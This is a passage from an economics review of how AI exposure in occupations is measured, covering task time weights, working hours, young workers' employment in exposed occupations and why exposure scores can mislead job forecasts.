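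Concentrating AI exposure in a few tasks helps workers because they can move their time to other tasks. If AI files a sales manager's expense reports, the manager spends the time on customers and becomes more valuable to the company. If AI does a little of everything a customer service agent does, the agent has no untouched task to move to. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast an expense-report tool for academics with automatic telephone switching, which took over so much of the operators' work that it sharply reduced demand for them. This argument holds only if the remaining tasks are worth more of the worker's time, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model of bottlenecks.

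Hampole and colleagues weight tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings and not by time. The table shows why this could matter, using time shares as the weights for three hypothetical jobs with two tasks each:

| Job | Time shares | Task exposure | Average | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of each task | 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AI does one task | 50%, 50% | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
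| AI does the main task | 90%, 10% | 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If workers rated the two tasks as equally important, the third job would look just like the second. Its estimated average exposure would be too low and its estimated concentration too high, and both errors would make the job seem safer than it is.

Within companies, employment in well-paid, highly exposed jobs fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed jobs. But companies that adopted AI grew faster, which slightly more than offset the decline. Food preparation workers' share of employment fell even though AI barely affected their tasks, because their employers adopted little AI and grew more slowly. Overall, AI exposure accounts for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. Most of these changes happened before generative AI, which may be harder to confine to a few tasks.

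### Hours of work

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT, working time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in occupations three-quarters of the way up the AI exposure ranking than in those a quarter of the way up. If AI saves time on tasks, the opposite might be expected. The paper used American Time Use Survey diaries from about 124,000 people, covering 2004 to 2023.

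Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. AI can make an extra hour of work more productive, it can make effort easier to monitor, and workers with little bargaining power may be unable to turn the gains into free time. The second explanation has some support. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations exposed to AI monitoring, but not for the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them.

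An increase of 3.75 hours is almost a tenth of a 40-hour week, which seems too large an effect for the first year or so of a new technology. The sample also includes unemployed people, classified by their last occupation, so a rise in employment would be measured as longer hours. But the study is a useful warning against assuming that time saved on tasks becomes time off work.

### Employment of young workers

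*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides the best recent evidence on employment. It follows millions of US workers up to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. It finds no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

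The decline comes mainly from fewer people starting work rather than from layoffs. The Dallas Fed found that fewer young people were moving straight into exposed occupations from outside the workforce. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the rate at which young people start jobs in these occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, although the result is only just statistically significant. This helps explain why their unemployment figures have changed little. The survey has no previous occupation to record for someone who has never had a job, and that person may stay in education or take other work instead.

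The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which published the payroll study, calls the patterns descriptive and says they cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap's timing and continued widening are consistent with AI as a cause, but other changes since 2022 may have affected the same occupations.

Time shares might also explain part of the difference between age groups. The payroll study gives everyone in an occupation the same exposure score, but SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that junior staff often do more of the routine research, analysis and writing. If junior analysts spend 80% of their time on exposed tasks and senior analysts 40%, a single score for analysts is wrong for both. Measuring time shares separately for junior and senior staff would show whether young workers are faring worse because of the tasks they do or because companies find it easier to stop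 hiring than to dismiss people.

### A test of time weights

Massenkoff and McCrory's time-weighted measure tracks the government's projections, while the older ratings alone do not. But their measure also adds data on Claude use, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference. A test of the time weights would change only the weights. Bick and colleagues instead tested scores that gave different credit for further software, and Yin and Ogut changed the source of the logs.

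A researcher could compare the weighting methods fairly simply by combining one set of task ratings in three ways: with the usual core and supplemental weights, with Bouquet and Sheffi's frequency shares, and with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time shares. The researcher would then use each version to predict the same outcome for occupations left out of the fitting, and choose the one with the smallest errors.

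Whether people use AI at all is a poor outcome for testing time weights, because it counts someone who uses AI for ten minutes a week the same as someone who uses it all day. Time weights should do better at predicting the share of working hours that people spend on AI-assisted tasks, or the hours they save. Employment is a harder test because so much else affects it. The payroll study could still provide one if its occupations were sorted into fifths again using time weights, to see whether the gap for young workers became wider or narrower.

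Most occupations would be of little use to the researcher, because their scores hardly depend on the weights. The useful ones are those whose scores change with the weights, such as actuaries and massage therapists. Estimating a share of around 40% to within five percentage points in one occupation takes about 370 respondents. Covering 40 such occupations would take nearly 15,000, slightly more than Bick and colleagues surveyed in total.

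If time weights predicted less well, the reason could be that time doesn't matter or that the estimated time shares are wrong. The researcher could find out which by measuring durations in some of the 40 occupations and rerunning the test with the measured shares.

### When the score is right and the forecast is wrong

A well-known study identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but Massenkoff and McCrory note that most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later. The study may have been right that the work could move abroad, but that did not make it a useful forecast of job losses. Measures of AI exposure have the same problem, because the number of people an employer needs depends on more than what AI could do.

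An insurer with 100 claims clerks shows how much each of these factors can matter. In this example, AI halves the time exposed work takes, the clerks who use AI use it for all their exposed work, and the number of claims is expected to grow by 10%.

| Assumption | Exposed time | Clerks using AI | Growth in claims | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 34% | 10% | 97 |
| Usual weights instead of time shares | 80% | 34% | 10% | 95 |
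| Every clerk uses AI | 68% | 100% | 10% | 73 |
| No growth in claims | 68% | 34% | 0% | 88 |

Replacing the time shares with the usual weights changes the forecast for this occupation by two clerks, while changing the assumption about adoption changes it by 24. The choice of weights would matter more for massage therapists, whose exposure falls by almost two-thirds.

Growth in demand can outweigh the labour saved, as it may have done for radiologists. The software may also cost a small insurer more than the labour it saves. Regulation can stop people from using AI for work it does well, which may be why Claude handles no drug refills. None of these would be a fault in the exposure score, and better time shares would not correct for them.

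Employment figures alone are not enough to distinguish these causes from errors in the score. If receptionists rarely use AI, their score may be too high, or their employers may forbid it. A timed trial could show which. If receptionists finish their work in half the time with AI and the quality holds up, the score is right and something else is limiting use. If they save only a few minutes a day, the score is too high, and changes in price or regulation would not make the forecast come true.
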